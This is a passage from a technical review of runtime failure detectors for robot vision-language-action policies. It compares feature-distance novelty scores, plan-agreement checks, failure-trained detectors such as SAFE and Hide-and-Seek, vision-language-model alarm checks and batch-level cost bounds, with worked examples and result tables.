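*VLA-FAIL* uses the OR rule. It combines the last-layer Mahalanobis distance with a check on whether successive action plans agree. On most tasks, π0.5 plans 20 actions, carries out ten and then plans again, so the last ten actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first ten of the new one. The check averages

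|old position − new position| / range of the planned movement

over those moments and the three directions of hand movement. A disagreement of 5 mm therefore counts as 0.5 during a 1 cm insertion but only 0.01 during a 50 cm reach.

A policy can change its plan once for a good reason, so the check smooths its score. Each update keeps 90% of the previous score and adds 10% of the new one. If plans suddenly become inconsistent and stay that way, the smoothed score takes seven updates to get halfway to its new level. The feature distance needs no smoothing and often responds earlier.

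In the real-world tests, a robot arm stacked toy blocks, put cubes in a drawer, nested cups, moved a carrot in a toy kitchen, stacked T-shaped objects and filled a toy mixer. Two policies, π0.5 and X-VLA, performed each task, typically in about 80 rollouts. Every rollout ran to the time limit even if the robot had already succeeded, so a monitor couldn't recognise failures by their length. The table shows failures detected, then successes flagged, for selected cases.

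| Task and policy | Feature distance | Plan agreement | Either signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, X-VLA | 96% / 7% | 40% / 0% | 96% / 7% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 61% / 12% | 50% / 25% | 69% / 33% |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 1% / 5% | 89% / 7% | 89% / 12% |
| T-shaped objects, π0.5 | 53% / 0% | 35% / 0% | 66% / 0% |
| Mixer, π0.5 | 24% / 0% | 17% / 0% | 33% / 0% |
| Average of 11 cases | 51% / 5% | 67% / 7% | 79% / 10% |

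The average omits cups with π0.5, because the paper lists identical results for both policies there, which is probably a copying error.

Each signal missed most failures in some cases where the other did well. The plan check worked best when the robot moved jerkily. The feature distance was better when the robot repeated the same attempt endlessly or made a standard movement that didn't fit the scene. Compared with the plan check alone, the OR rule on average detected 12 percentage points more of the failures and flagged about two percentage points more of the successes.

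Combining the plan check with the feature distance can also make detection worse. With π0.5 in the kitchen, the plan check alone had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.99. Adding the feature distance, which scored 0.62 on its own, lowered it to 0.74. Neither signal reliably detects a policy that confidently does the wrong thing, such as stopping early or ignoring the instruction.

The false-alarm rates were low largely because of the calibration. The researchers drew the 20 calibration rollouts at random from the successful evaluation rollouts, which could include changed setups, and excluded those 20 from the test. The calibration data therefore resembled the test data, and the feature distance flagged about 5% of successes, as intended. In a new room, the two sets of data wouldn't match as well. Most policies also failed in the changed setups, so these tests contained little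 harmless novelty.

The two studies favour opposite rules partly because their thresholds differ. In FIPER's tests, RND flagged 55% of successful runs, so requiring a second signal as well could remove many false alarms. In *VLA-FAIL*, each signal flagged only 5% to 7% of successful runs but missed many failures, so raising an alarm on either signal helped more than requiring both.

### Learning from recorded failures

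A novelty score measures distance from successful rollouts only. If engineers also have failed rollouts, they can use the difference

*s*(*z*) = distance to successful features − distance to failed features.

Suppose a frame with a harmless new background has a distance of 5 to the successes and 6 to the failures, while a frame with a slipping grasp has a distance of 4 to the successes and 1 to the failures. If the score is only the distance to the successes, the background scores higher than the slip (5 against 4). Subtracting the distance to the failures gives −1 for the background and 3 for the slip, so the slip correctly scores higher.

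*SAFE* compared such differences with small neural networks trained to predict failure from a policy's last-layer features. The simulated tests covered OpenVLA, two versions of π0 and a reproduction of π0, with some tasks held out as new. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four policies.

| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, difference | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine), difference | 0.813 | 0.739 |
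| logpZO, difference | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| Simplest trained network | 0.814 | 0.780 |

The trained network was no better than nearest neighbours on familiar tasks and four points better on new ones, though its lead varied between tests. With the reproduced π0, the Mahalanobis score fell from 0.884 on familiar tasks to 0.528 on new ones, while the network fell only from 0.895 to 0.848. With the original π0, the Mahalanobis score did slightly better than the network on new tasks, at 0.743 against 0.733.

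All of these detectors had access to failed rollouts, so the comparison shows that a trained network can use failure data better than a distance-based score can, but not how much the failure data itself helps.

Results were much weaker on a real Franka arm. The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a door and unfolding a cloth, and held out three tasks at a time. No detector exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 on the new tasks. The researchers suspect that failures on such different tasks have too little in common. With conformal thresholds calibrated on familiar tasks, *SAFE*'s false-alarm rate on new tasks stayed near the intended level in two of five test settings and exceeded it in the other three.

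*SAFE* treats every step of a failed rollout as a failure, although the robot may have worked normally until the last few seconds. Park and colleagues address this with a detector called Hide-and-Seek, which also needs only the outcome of each rollout as a label. Training pushes the highest score in a failed rollout above the highest score in a successful one by a set margin. It also finds the sharpest rise within each failed rollout and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. If a robot picks up a carrot properly and then drops it beside the bowl, the detector can learn to give the grasp a low score and the drop a high one.

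The next table gives balanced accuracy on new tasks. The distances again used failed as well as successful rollouts.

| Test | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | *SAFE*'s simplest network | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.513 | 0.639 | 0.775 | 0.834 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.634 | 0.623 | 0.801 | 0.892 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.611 | 0.704 | 0.641 | 0.713 |
| π0.5, real cubes | 0.681 | 0.658 | 0.797 | 0.914 |
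| π0.5, real kitchen | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.878 | 0.972 |

Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy on the real robot implies that it flagged at most 17% of successes on the new cube tasks and at most 6% on the new kitchen tasks. This is the best evidence that a detector can reduce false alarms without missing more failures. On VLABench, however, its lead over nearest neighbours is smaller than the variation between runs. The new real-robot tasks also came from the same two groups as the training tasks, so they were probably less varied than the 13 tasks in the *SAFE* experiment.

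A detector trained on failures may miss kinds of failure that were not in its training data, and examples of failure take effort to collect. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, cite an earlier classifier that needed around 2,000 recorded attempts, or two hours of data.

### Checking alarms with a vision-language model

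Rolland and colleagues' method, FIDeL, detects anomalies, then checks whether they matter. To detect them, it compares new observations with demonstrations by *optimal transport*, which finds the way to turn one collection of points into another with the least total movement. For example, turning the values 0 and 4 into 1 and 5 takes a total movement of 2, because each value moves by 1. If an unfamiliar object changes the 4 to a 9, the total rises to 5. A vision-language model then judges whether the anomaly is a genuine failure.

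This check is a form of AND rule, since it can cancel an alarm but can't add one. Suppose a novelty score detects 80% of failures and flags 50% of successes. If the model dismisses a tenth of the correct alarms and four fifths of the false ones, the monitor will detect 72% of failures and flag 10% of successes.

Rolland and colleagues report a 17.38% gain in accuracy on the BotFails test set. Accuracy counts missed failures and false alarms together, so this figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer false alarms.

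Park and colleagues tested a vision-language model as a monitor without a novelty score to select the frames. Its balanced accuracy in simulation was 0.712, and each judgement took 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.843 and a thousandth of a second for Hide-and-Seek. A single frame judged as a failure flagged the whole rollout. Using the model only after an alarm would save time and give it fewer chances to flag a rollout wrongly. But a two-second delay could still be too long if the gripper is about to drop something.

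### Judging a batch of attempts

Farid and colleagues train the policy with a proven upper limit on its expected cost in the training environments. If the cost over a batch of attempts in a new environment is too high to be consistent with that limit, their detector reports that the change has made the policy worse.

For the towel robot, suppose the limit is a failure rate of 10%, and the detector raises an alarm if the robot botches at least four of ten folds. In a new room, the probability of an alarm is 1.3% if the true failure rate is still 10%, however strange the room looks, and 83% if the rate has risen to 50%. The drawback is that nobody gets a warning until the robot has botched four folds. Engineers could also run a feature score during those ten attempts, then use the outcomes to judge whether its alarms in that room deserve attention.
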